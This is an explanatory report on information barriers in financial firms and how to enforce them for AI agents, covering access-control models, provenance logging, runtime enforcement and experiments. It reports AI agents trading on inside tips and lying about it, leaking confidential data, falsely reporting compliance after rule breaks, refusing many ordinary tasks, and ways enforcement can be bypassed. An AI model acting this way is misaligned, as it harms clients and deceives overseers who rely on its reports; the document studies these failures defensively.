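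Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, illustrates the rules with two consultants, John and Jane, and files on two banks and an oil company. Here is the example with a few steps added:

| Step | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John opens a Bank A file | Allowed | He has read nothing yet |
| 2 | John adds a note to the Bank A file | Allowed | He has read only Bank A's files |
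| 3 | John asks for a Bank B file | Refused | The banks compete, and he has read Bank A's files |
| 4 | John opens an oil company file | Allowed | The oil company is in a different class |
| 5 | Jane opens a Bank B file, then the oil company file | Allowed | She has never read Bank A's files |
| 6 | John tries to copy Bank A's loan losses into the oil company file | Refused | He has read confidential files from another dataset |

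John and Jane get different answers about Bank B only because of what they read earlier. If John had read about Bank B first, the computer would have blocked his access to Bank A instead.

Step 6 shows why the read rule is not enough. If John could copy the loan losses into the oil company file, Jane could read them there. She would then know secrets of both banks, although neither she nor John had opened a file that the read rule forbids.

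Analysts still need to compare a client with its industry. Brewer and Nash therefore allow *sanitised* information, disguised so that readers can't identify the company. It is kept in a separate dataset that everyone may read, and reading it doesn't remove any of a user's permissions. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitising works, which requires enough companies to keep any one of them from being identified. Suppose the system publishes the average loan loss of the two banks as 3 percent. Jane knows that Bank B lost 2 percent, so she can work out that Bank A lost 4 percent. The write rule also prevents anyone who has read a bank's confidential files from adding to the sanitised dataset, so a firm has to exempt whoever prepares the sanitised data.

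Brewer and Nash proved that under these rules confidential information stays in its own company's dataset, and that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. It may need more, because analysts choose freely. If a firm's five analysts each take a different car maker and all pick Oil Company A, none of them may read Oil Company B's files.

Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, rechecked these proofs by computer. They found that the original never defined a flow of information and left it unclear whether permission to write includes permission to read. After tightening the definitions, they proved all four original theorems. They also tested a weaker system that lets a user keep an earlier permission to write after opening another company's files, and the software detected that this breaks the write rule. A practical system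 could warn John at step 4 that opening the oil company file will stop him from editing Bank A's.

The conflict classes are too simple, because conflicts do not always sort firms into separate groups. Capozucca and colleagues credit this objection to T. Y. Lin, who raised it in 1989. A bank that also sells insurance competes with an ordinary bank and with an insurer, but those two may not compete with each other. A list of conflicting pairs solves this problem, and at least one Unix version of the model uses one.

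### Users who can no longer write

Sandhu's main criticism is that the write rule makes the system nearly useless for work. After step 4, John has read two companies' files, so he cannot write to any file. He can't finish his note on Bank A or put his advice to the oil company into the system. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found write permission very restricted in the original model and proposed a modified version with more walls.

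Sandhu argued that the problem comes from treating a person and a program as the same thing. The write rule helps against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly copies Bank A's figures while John uses it for something else, but it can't stop John from telephoning a newspaper. Sandhu would therefore trust John, as his employer already must, and restrict the programs he runs.

In Sandhu's version, every file has a label with one slot for each conflict-of-interest class. Suppose the first slot is for banks and the second is for oil companies. Bank A's files are then labeled [Bank A, –], the oil company's files [–, Oil], and public files [–, –]. A file that combines information from Bank A and the oil company is labeled [Bank A, Oil]. No user may hold a label that combines Bank A with Bank B. The labels form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label that covers both.

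John also has a label, which grows as he reads. When he logs in, he chooses any label that his own covers, and every program he runs in that session keeps it. A program may read files whose labels its own label covers, and may write only to files whose labels cover its own. John can therefore

- log in as [Bank A, –] and edit Bank A's files, but not open the oil company's;
- log in as [–, Oil] and do the reverse; or
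- log in as [Bank A, Oil], read both, and save a comparison that Jane can't open.

This lets John work again, but he can read about Bank A in the morning and type what he remembers into an oil company file in the afternoon. The scheme suits an AI agent better than it suits John, as long as the agent starts each session with an empty memory. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the notes need a label too.

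### Rival clients and rival departments

Brewer and Nash's model separates rival clients, whereas the wall in a securities firm separates functions. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes this wall as running between the advisory and trading divisions. In Project Lantern, Alder and Birch are competitors, so the model would put them in the same conflict-of-interest class. It would then stop bankers who had read Alder's plan from opening Birch's data room, even though they need to, and would let a newly hired trader who had read nothing open Alder's plan.

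A bank can adapt the model by putting its deal files and its trading systems in one class, as if they were rival companies. Anyone who has used one may then not open the other. This blocks the new trader from the deal files once he has logged in to a trading system, though it would be safer to record traders as having used these systems from their first day. It also stops the banker who moves to the trading floor with old permissions from using both. But the model's record of what people have read never expires, so the bank would have to add a rule for when a wall-crossing ends.

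*Data Flow Control* (2026) mentions a looser version, in which an analyst may see advisory data and trading data separately but may not combine them. This rule would be easier to work under, but it does little about an analyst who remembers advisory data while looking at trading data.

### Noninterference

The rules so far restrict who may open or change a file. Computer scientists at SRI, a research institute, also defined what it means for no information to get across at all. One part of a system is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees. In a bank, this would mean that the trading floor sees exactly what it would have seen if the bankers had never worked on Alder's bid.

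*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows why a single run of a system is generally not enough to check whether confidential information influenced its actions. Suppose a trading program buys 10,000 Birch shares at ten o'clock while Alder's plan is in the deal room. If the program would have bought them anyway, the plan did not interfere. If it would have bought nothing without the plan, there was a leak. The log can be identical in both cases, because telling them apart requires a second run without the plan, which never happened.

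Other security rules are easier to check. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples forbids a system from writing to the network after it reads a file. An auditor can test this on a single log by looking for a file read followed by a network write.

A firm can rerun a program with Alder's plan removed and everything else the same, and see whether the program still makes the purchase. If the program is deterministic, a change in its behaviour proves a leak. Finding no change is much weaker evidence that the barrier held, because a different secret might have had an effect. A bank can't do this with people, which is why the economists had to rely on indirect comparisons.

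The comparison is harder when a system's output is partly random. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so listing the possible outputs would not reveal the leak. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time. Language models' outputs usually vary by chance too, so a firm would have to run an agent many times with and without the plan and compare how often it recommends Birch.

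Strict noninterference is also stricter than a bank wants. When the control room puts Birch on the restricted list, it uses a secret to decide what brokers may do. Withholding a research report or cutting a trading limit can also change what people outside the barrier see or do because of a secret. A bank that uses any of these controls needs a definition with exceptions for approved releases of information, which computer scientists call *declassification*.

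### What Janssen says a log must contain

In the July technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) asks a narrower question about a single run: did information derived from a private-side source reach a public-side recipient? In Janssen's example, AI agent A may read a deal room that contains MNPI, and AI agent B may send messages to a trading desk. Both agents stay within their permissions, and the barrier has failed only if something A read in the deal room reached the desk through B.

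Suppose their log has the four entries in the second column below.

| Time | Plain log | What a labelled provenance record adds |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | A reads a news article | The article is public |
| 10:02 | A reads file 17 | File 17 is on the private side |
| 10:04 | A sends note 5 to B | Note 5 derives from file 17 |
| 10:06 | B sends message 9 to the desk | Message 9 derives from note 5, and the desk is on the public side |

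If A had written note 5 entirely from the news article, the barrier would have held, but the plain log would be the same. An auditor therefore cannot tell from that log alone whether the barrier held. With the third column, the auditor can trace message 9 back to note 5 and then to file 17.

Janssen argues that the record needs both the labels and the links. Without labels, an auditor could trace the message to file 17 but could not tell that the file was confidential or that the desk was on the public side. If the links were missing instead, the auditor would see a confidential read followed by a message to a trader, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the message drew on the file. Making the log tamper-proof doesn't fill either gap, since it only protects the entries that are there.

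This is hard to dispute for the kind of log Janssen describes, but that log leaves out the text of messages, which banks have to keep. If message 9 reads "Alder will pay $55 for Birch", an auditor can see what happened without a provenance record. The record matters for a message like "Birch looks cheap", which A could have taken from either source.

Investigators can also use evidence from outside the log. In the Douglas Aircraft case, Blair inferred the crucial tip from how the people involved behaved. Janssen's argument allows for such findings, but it means that a firm relying only on its agents' logs will sometimes be unable to show that its barrier held, even when it did.

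Janssen limits the claim to information that passes through points where software can record it. The record would miss

- information that stays inside the model and influences it later;
- tools whose workings the firm can't observe;
- a summary that no longer shows where its contents came from;
- a person who reads one screen and types into another; and
- the timing of an action, which can itself be a signal.

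A decision to do nothing is also hard to trace. The silence of Citigroup's transport analyst may have tipped off traders, but a missing report leaves no entry in a log. Even a record with every label and link can be incomplete or false, so Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient.

Janssen plans to test the argument on three panels of specialists in auditing, data protection and similar fields. All three would answer the same questions about the same cases, including whether an information barrier held. The first panel would get a plain log, the second a log with links but no legal labels, and the third a log with both. Panelists could also answer that the record is not enough to decide. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on links, Janssen would accept that the criterion is false or trivial in that setting.

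The July version contains only the plan, and Janssen had not yet recruited the panels. The cases come from European enforcement over automated decisions, so even a clear result would be indirect evidence about deal rooms.

### Stopping a message before it goes out

Information-flow control builds such a record while the agents work and uses it to block forbidden messages. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which track how secret information is, from integrity labels, which track how far the system can trust it. An earlier system, FIDES, keeps both labels for whatever is in an agent's working memory.

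Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a more detailed design called FORGE. It works outside the language model and does not depend on the model's cooperation:

1. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event.
2. It links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Since nobody can see which parts of its history a model used, FORGE links each message the model writes to everything in the history the model received.
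3. When an agent tries to do something with an outside effect, such as sending an e-mail, FORGE holds the action and checks it against the firm's rules.
4. FORGE then releases the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. Palumbo and colleagues' main example stops an agent from sending secrets outside after it has read an untrusted document. For an information barrier, three similar rules would do:

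```
Confidential(e) :- DealRoomFile(e).
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, x), Confidential(x).
Deny(a) :- SendToPublicSide(a), Confidential(a).
```

The first line makes every deal-room file confidential. The second makes an event confidential if it depends on a confidential event. FORGE applies this second line repeatedly, so confidentiality carries along a chain of any length and from one agent to another. The third blocks any confidential message to the public side.

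In the example, file 17 is confidential under the first line. Note 5 depends on file 17 and message 9 depends on note 5, so both are confidential under the second line. The desk is on the public side, and FORGE blocks message 9 before it leaves.

FORGE would also block the message if A had written note 5 entirely from the news article, because file 17 was in A's history by then. A link in FORGE means only that one item may have influenced another. If an auditor finds no chain of links from a deal-room file to a message, the information did not travel by any route that FORGE records, but finding a chain does not prove that it did travel, because A may have ignored the file.

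The same caution makes agents less useful. Palumbo and colleagues measured this with AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. They gave the agent a standard defence that repeats the user's request, then added FORGE with one of two sets of rules.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
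| Repeating the request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus FORGE with FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| The same, plus FORGE with rules about each action's sources | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FIDES's rules forbid any consequential action once the agent's working memory contains untrusted material. The more detailed rules check where an action's target came from and whether the user asked for its effect, and they recovered more than half of the lost tasks with little loss of security. Both sets of rules defend against attacks that try to hijack an agent, which is a different problem from an honest agent that has read a deal file. But a bank with an information barrier must still make the same choice between cutting an agent off from the public side once it has read anything confidential and trying to judge each message, which carries more risk.

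FORGE can also require an approval, much as a control room approves a wall-crossing. In a system that reviews the safety of medicines, Palumbo and colleagues required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before it could use a government drug database. Approvals did not carry over between sessions. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. With FORGE, they still reached the correct answer every time.

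Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces its rules holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and its facts are accurate. If an agent's code opens its own network connection, messages sent over it may bypass FORGE. In the AgentDojo test, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. The rules can be wrong too, for example if somebody forgets to mark a new folder as part of the deal room.

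### Other designs, and where they leak

The simplest precaution is to give public-side agents no access to deal files. *Artificial Organisations* points out that an agent without access cannot open a document whatever its instructions, whereas a firm has to train and supervise its staff. That is an advantage, but it would not have helped in Janssen's example, because agent B never had access to the deal room and received the information from agent A.

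*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a ledger for the whole organisation. The ledger records when an agent opens data on one side of a named barrier, and a policy engine then blocks that agent from any action involving the other side. This is Brewer and Nash's read rule with departments in place of companies. In the paper's example, an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal hands a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, so the advisory agent can end up with material from both sides although neither agent broke a rule on its own.

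Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework without experiments, and all three work at Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine. They acknowledge that some problems remain unsolved. They think barrier tags should at least pass from an agent that carries out a task to the agent that assigned it, but they have not settled what else should pass. Kyvvu's ledger takes a moment to update across agents, so it could miss a breach when many agents act at once. An agent may also write a single script that reads a deal file and sends a message. Unless the firm breaks the script into steps, the engine detects only that the agent ran some code.

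Another approach is to limit what agents can say to each other. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes agents communicate through forms with fixed fields instead of free text. Software checks each form against the rules before delivery and can mask a field, such as a patient's telephone number. In tests on health care, supply chain and travel tasks, this stopped all the attacks and added about 5 percent to the running time. A form leaves much less room for a secret than a paragraph does, but in a bank one field may be enough to reveal it. If the advisory agent sends a research request with "Birch" in the company field, it can tip off the recipient, just as a banker's sudden question can tip off an analyst.

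A database can enforce some rules itself by checking which rows contributed to each query result, then removing any result that breaks a rule or cancelling the query (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*). A bank could use this to cancel any query that joins its deal table to its trading table. The check covers only what happens inside the database, however, so an agent could run two permitted queries and combine the answers in its own working memory. Summers and colleagues say their method does not yet cover multi-step work with outside tools.

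All these systems need some way to let harmless messages through. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules that can allow an action, deny it, or make the system ask first. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), an agent's working memory takes a higher label once the agent has read a protected record. A second language model then approves each outgoing message only if it is unrelated in meaning to the protected records. This would let through a note based purely on the news article, unless the article was also about Birch. But the decision then depends on a model's judgement, so the firm loses the certainty of fixed rules.

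The resulting log is itself a risk, because linking every message to the deal file behind it records much of what the barrier protects. Anyone who can read the log is effectively above the wall. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting it in two. Auditors could routinely read the labels, times and decisions, while the text of files and messages would stay under stricter control for use in investigations. Even the first part would need care in a bank, because an entry that connects Birch to the deal room reveals the secret without any text.

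## Experiments on whether AI systems respect information barriers

A firm would need fewer controls around an AI agent it could trust to keep a secret. Researchers have tested whether agents trade on an inside tip, and what they pass on when given a mixture of confidential and ordinary material. The trading tests are better known, but the disclosure tests are closer to the purpose of a barrier, which is to stop confidential information from reaching people who shouldn't have it.

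### The 2023 trading experiment

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had OpenAI's GPT-4, under the name Alpha, manage the portfolio of an invented firm called WhiteStone. Public market data suggested holding shares in Linear Group. Then a colleague, Sally, wrote that she had heard from a reliable source about a surprise merger at Linear, and that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered them trading on inside information.

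*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration that Apollo gave at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Alpha, the bot, first declined to trade because it considered the risk too high. The user then told it that the merger announcement was hours away, that an industry downturn could finish WhiteStone, and that "we're all counting on you". Alpha reasoned that the company's survival outweighed the risk, and it traded. It told its manager, Amy, that it had relied on market information and internal discussion, and it lied when she asked directly whether it had known about the merger.

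Scheurer and colleagues also varied the instructions, the pressure and the chance of getting caught, and all three substantially changed how often the model traded. Others have sometimes failed to replicate the trade, according to a post about *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), a study of whether language models would misuse customers' money.

The experiment starts after the barrier has failed, because Sally has already given the trader MNPI. It therefore shows what an agent might do with that information, but not how the agent might get it. Alpha's false report matters more to an auditor, who may have little other evidence of why an agent traded.

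### The same tip on later models

In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (November 2025), Henselmans and Prinzhorn gave the scenario to six newer models at different *temperatures*. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Claude and GPT models refused at every setting. DeepSeek and Qwen models traded in about 3 to 5 percent of runs at a temperature of zero and in 30 to 50 percent at 0.7. Mistral's model traded less often as the temperature rose.

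Their research group, the Aithos Foundation, then varied the scenario's wording. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports the results of running 36 versions 300 times each on seven models. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 again refused. Llama 3.3 traded in 43 percent of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88 percent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. A bank that tested Llama with only one version could have approved or rejected it because of the fictional firm's name.

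The published wording produced more trades than the average rewrite. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* reports a follow-up with 200 rewrites of different lengths. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85 percent of runs on the original text and 1 percent on much shorter versions. Aithos suspects that newer models were trained on accounts of the experiment and now imitate it, but the shorter versions may also put less pressure on the model. Llama 2, which Meta released before the experiment became public, traded more often as the text got longer, with no peak at the published version. Length must therefore affect at least some models, regardless of whether they were trained on accounts of the experiment.

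Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues against treating Alpha's lie as the model's own plan. The prompt gave GPT-4 a character, a goal and a reason to hide something, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it can also give a false answer even when it assigns a higher probability to the true one.

Shkolnikov tested two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, by measuring how strongly each favoured a false answer before it chose an answer. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was higher by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. So the models were responding to whether the lie could work. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative.

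Telling the models outright to credit public analysis raised concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a motive. This supports Shkolnikov's view that much of the behaviour comes from the prompt. A false trading report misleads a bank's control room wherever the idea came from, but the source matters for the remedy. If pressure in the prompt causes the lie, the bank can reduce that pressure by changing the agent's instructions.

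### Teams of agents

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven *open-weight* models (ones anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. One agent did the whole job in half the runs, and three agents shared it in the rest. Of the three, Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and reported to the manager. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure.

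| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the lie when questioned, if it hid the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams lied twice as often overall because they traded twice as often. Once they had made a trade, they were hardly more likely to lie about it.

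Ethical instructions worked much better on a single agent than on teams of three. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams with ethical instructions traded and kept up the lie in 80 percent of runs. That was 71 percentage points more than for a single agent, which implies a rate of about 9 percent for the latter.

The job descriptions may explain part of the gap. Maya's job was to pass on relevant public *and private* market signals, so Elena received the tip as part of a colleague's normal work. In a bank, the equivalent would be telling a private-side agent to send the trading desk anything useful. The experiment shows that such a team is dangerous, but a team with better-designed roles might do much better.

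Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and the 62 percent in the last row fell to 30 percent. A further round, in which a small honest model guided each model's own answers, lowered it to 15 percent. The models' scores on three standard tests of ability fell by about 3 points at most. A bank could not accept a 15 percent rate, but the scenario puts the models under far more pressure than they would face on most working days.

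In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and co-authors studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They traced much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it to someone else. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

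A control room solves the same problem among people. A trader who notices something odd may assume that somebody else will report it, but the control room's staff have no such excuse. Making one agent responsible for the outcome is probably not enough, though. Elena was responsible for the portfolio and alone decided whether to trade, but nobody on the team was responsible for the rule, and her teams still traded in two-thirds of runs.

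A safety lead can also differ from a control room in other ways. A control room does not share the desk's profit target, it can compare trades with deals the traders don't know about, and internal auditors check its work. A safety lead that runs on the same model as its teammates and reads only what they send it has none of these advantages, and may accept the same bad argument. None of these experiments included an agent with a watch list and independent access to the trading records, so nobody knows how much that would help.

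### What agents pass on

Most tests of what agents disclose are based on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient's records may go to a doctor but not to a loan officer. An information barrier is a written norm of this kind, under which Birch's forecasts may go to the deal team but not to the trading desk.

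In early tests such as ConfAIde, researchers asked a model in a single exchange whether it should share a secret. PrivacyLens tested agents that use tools and, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, revealed a gap between stating a privacy norm and following it. AgentDAM covers agents that browse the web, and MAGPIE covers groups of agents that need some private information to reach a joint result. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends this testing to conversations between two agents.

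The closest to a bank is a simulated office built by Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*. An agent searches e-mails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to a manager, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another part of the organisation, or an outsider. In each of the 125 tasks it should normally pass on four items and withhold four others, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept. These are the results for five of the nine models:

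| Model | Tasks with any leak | Tasks with a leak to a peer | Tasks with a leak to an outsider | Necessary items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 36.0% | 19.1% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 66.7% | 45.8% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out almost half of what it should have sent. On average, the nine models leaked information in 36 percent of tasks when the recipient was a peer and 23 percent when it was an outsider. These averages are rough because there were only 25 tasks for each type of recipient. Still, the difference is a bad sign for banks, because information barriers separate colleagues, and the models seem to treat the boundary between the company and outsiders as the main one.

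GPT-5 leaked more often when the user told it to be thorough, and the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled when the user also listed places to look. GPT-5 also delivered less of the necessary information. A banker who asks for a note to a colleague and adds "check the Lantern folder" would be giving much the same kind of instruction. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions delivered more of the necessary information but also leaked more. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made little difference.

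Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages and to-do lists. On average the agents leaked something in 67.9 percent of the scenarios. The researchers had searched for scenarios that tempt agents to leak, so this figure is far too high as an estimate for normal work. It is more useful for comparing agents:

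- Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81 percent of scenarios and leaked in 14 percent.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97 percent and leaked in 98 percent.
- GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19 percent, but it refused 42 percent of the tasks.

A bank that chose an agent by how many tasks it completed would have picked Gemini, the one that leaked most.

Claude also did worse when it had to operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. Opus 4.7 leaked information in six of the 14 tasks in which it produced something. In one, a user asked it to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update, and it sent all 12, including four she should not have seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in eight of ten such tasks, and once put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

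### Instructions compared with outside enforcement

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Both research groups tried this, and Goel and Gurevych also had a second model remove sensitive items from each draft before it went out. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tests FlowSeal, the system described earlier, which runs outside the agent and checks its outgoing messages.

| Defence | Leaks | Usefulness |
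|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% of tasks, down to 21.3% | 93% of necessary items, down to 81% |
| Telling GPT-5 to reason about the recipient and each item (Fu and colleagues) | 27.8% of tasks, down to 22.1% | 93% of necessary items, down to 85% |
| Three kinds of instruction, average of three models (Goel and Gurevych) | 37.7% of scenarios, down to 12.5–15.4% | 63% of scenarios, up to 79–86% |
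| A second model that edits each draft, same three models (Goel and Gurevych) | 37.7% of scenarios, down to 10.2% | 63% of scenarios, down to 22.5% |
| FlowSeal, against people trying to extract secrets | 0–3.3% of sensitive items | 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best instructions |

The rows count leaks differently, so only comparisons within one study are safe.

Instructions made GPT-5 somewhat less useful in the office test but made agents more useful in Goel and Gurevych's test. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4, one of the three models in the latter test, had refused so many tasks. The most useful instruction there required the agent to name the recipient and what that person may properly receive before writing. This step may have led an agent to do tasks it would otherwise have refused, because it identified what the agent could share.

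The editing model worked outside the agent and still did badly. It received each draft without the task, so it often deleted what the recipient needed. FlowSeal's checker, by contrast, can compare each message with the protected records. A checker outside the agent therefore also needs a way to identify which information is confidential. Janssen makes the same argument about logs.

FlowSeal's advantage is clearest when someone is trying to extract the secret. One set of instructions, written as a strict sequence of identity and consent checks, leaked 1.9 to 3.0 percent of sensitive items against the tricks its designers knew about, but 44 to 76 percent against three new ones. The second result should matter more to a bank, because a trader who wants to know about Project Lantern can keep rephrasing the question. In a smaller test with live e-mail and document accounts, the leak rate was 34.7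 percent under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

It reduced usefulness only slightly, but that result may not carry over to a bank. The harmless tasks called for no sensitive information, so they did not test the hard case, in which an agent has read Alder's plan and must still send a colleague a proper note about Birch's industry. Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE rules, which address a different threat, reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by much more, so the effect of enforcement on usefulness evidently depends a lot on the work.

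### When an approved exception sets a precedent

A wall-crossing is an approved exception to an information barrier, and seeing a properly approved exception can lead an AI agent to break the rules in a later case. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open-weight models lists of ten requests to delete files, pay refunds or remove software packages. The seventh item on each list was off limits, such as a file under a legal hold. The third item was either ordinary or resembled the seventh, except that someone had properly lifted its restriction.

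After the look-alike, every model was more likely to act on the forbidden item, though for two of the 13 the increase could be due to chance. Nemotron-3.5's violation rate rose from 5.5 to 52.9 percent of runs, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 0.5 to 23.4 percent. Qwen3.8-27B's rose only from zero to 1.1 percent.

The models seemed to copy their earlier decisions. When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the agent skipping the look-alike, the agent became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87 percent of the effect.

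Suppose an agent controls access to Project Lantern's files. The analyst who crossed the wall on September 21 asks for Birch's forecasts, and the agent correctly sends them. An hour later a second analyst, who has not crossed, makes the same request. If the models behave as they did with files and refunds, the agent is more likely to wrongly approve this request because it approved the first. The closest evidence comes from a smaller test in which agents answered questions for another model. Three of the agents were more likely to send a restricted value after giving two correct answers about information they could share.

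An auditor would have trouble finding the cause, because every step before the leak was correct. The agent's summary may make this harder. After deleting a file still on hold, one model wrote that it had found no conflicts and that the legal department had released the files. In a bank, a similar false entry in the wall-crossing log would look like an authorised crossing.

An AI system that refuses a request can also comply when asked again. When Tian and colleagues repeated a refused request ten times, each time in a new session, the worst-affected model complied at least once in about three-quarters of cases. An agent that wrongly agrees to 5 percent of requests has about a 51 percent chance of doing so at least once in 14 independent requests (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

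The bank should have ordinary software look up the person in the wall-crossing log before the agent releases anything. If the bank must let the agent decide, it should show the agent the person's current status with each request. Extra training also brought the safe rate close to 100 percent in the models that were retrained. The researchers studied only models small enough to run on one graphics processor, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may be less affected.

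### Testing an agent on a deal

*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives a more realistic example of how a barrier might fail. A sales trader asks the bank's internal assistant to summarise the firm's recent activity in a listed share. It does, and adds that the merger team expects to sign a deal the following Wednesday to sell the company. The trader does not ask for confidential information, and nobody pressures the assistant or tries to trick it.

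None of the experiments above tests quite this. In the trading scenario, the agent receives a scripted tip, and the office tests rely on judgements about what colleagues should know, whereas a bank would have a deal-team list. All the firms are invented, and many of the models are at least a year old. *ReguSim* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, but it tests compliance with exchange rules, not information barriers. In one case, an agent noted that a price was up 15.4 percent and that the limit was 10 percent, then placed an order at that price and claimed to have complied. This suggests that an agent's statement that it followed a rule is still poor evidence that it did.

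A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The WhiteStone story has been public since 2023, so a new model that refuses to trade may do so only because it learned about that story in training. A bank could avoid this by planting an invented deal among its real files and having public-side staff ask their usual questions, much as an auditor might plant invented trades among a reviewer's alerts. It should also ask the same questions with the deal removed and compare the answers, to catch hints that never mention the deal.

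The bank would need many test runs. If an agent leaks nothing in 300 independent tries, its true leak rate could still be about 1 percent, since an agent with that rate would pass this test about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day about companies with secret deals would leak about ten times a day.

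## Barriers for AI systems inside financial firms

An AI assistant can leak only the information it can access, and firms have given AI tools access to a great many documents. American brokers use generative AI most often to summarise text and extract information from documents, according to FINRA's *GenAI*, a new chapter in the regulator's 2026 oversight report. Firms are also adopting agents, which can take actions. LexisNexis' *GenAI in investment banking* (2026) cites the company's own industry report, which found that 63 percent of financial organisations have deployed them. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert lists the types of agents that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including some that watch for insider trading and others that place trades.

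### How the tools reach deal files

Suppose the bank connects an assistant to its e-mail, shared drives and client database while Project Lantern is under way. If the assistant has wider access than its users, anyone who can ask it a question can search the deal files. *The AI Insider Problem*, by the compliance consultancy ACA Group, gives the example of a junior employee who gets a summary of a confidential board paper because the source had the wrong permissions. An agent told to "prepare everything we know about this client" may search systems on both sides of the barrier.

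Staff can also enter confidential information into an AI tool themselves. If a banker pastes Alder's plan into a prompt, the assistant's history may keep a copy, and its summary can be as confidential as the plan. Some staff will use tools the bank never approved. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) cites an IBM-sponsored study in which 80 percent of American office workers used AI at work but only 22 percent relied entirely on their employer's tools. The study covered office workers in general, so the figures for deal teams may be quite different.

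Leaks through memory shared between projects are harder to notice. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a law firm's memorandum (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026), calls this "cross-deal contamination". If agents on several deals save what they learn to one knowledge base, an agent on another deal can retrieve Alder's plan, or infer it from related notes, without opening the Lantern folder. Training a model on internal documents carries a similar risk. According to the National Law Review, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, recognises that AI tools may retain sensitive information and reproduce it later.

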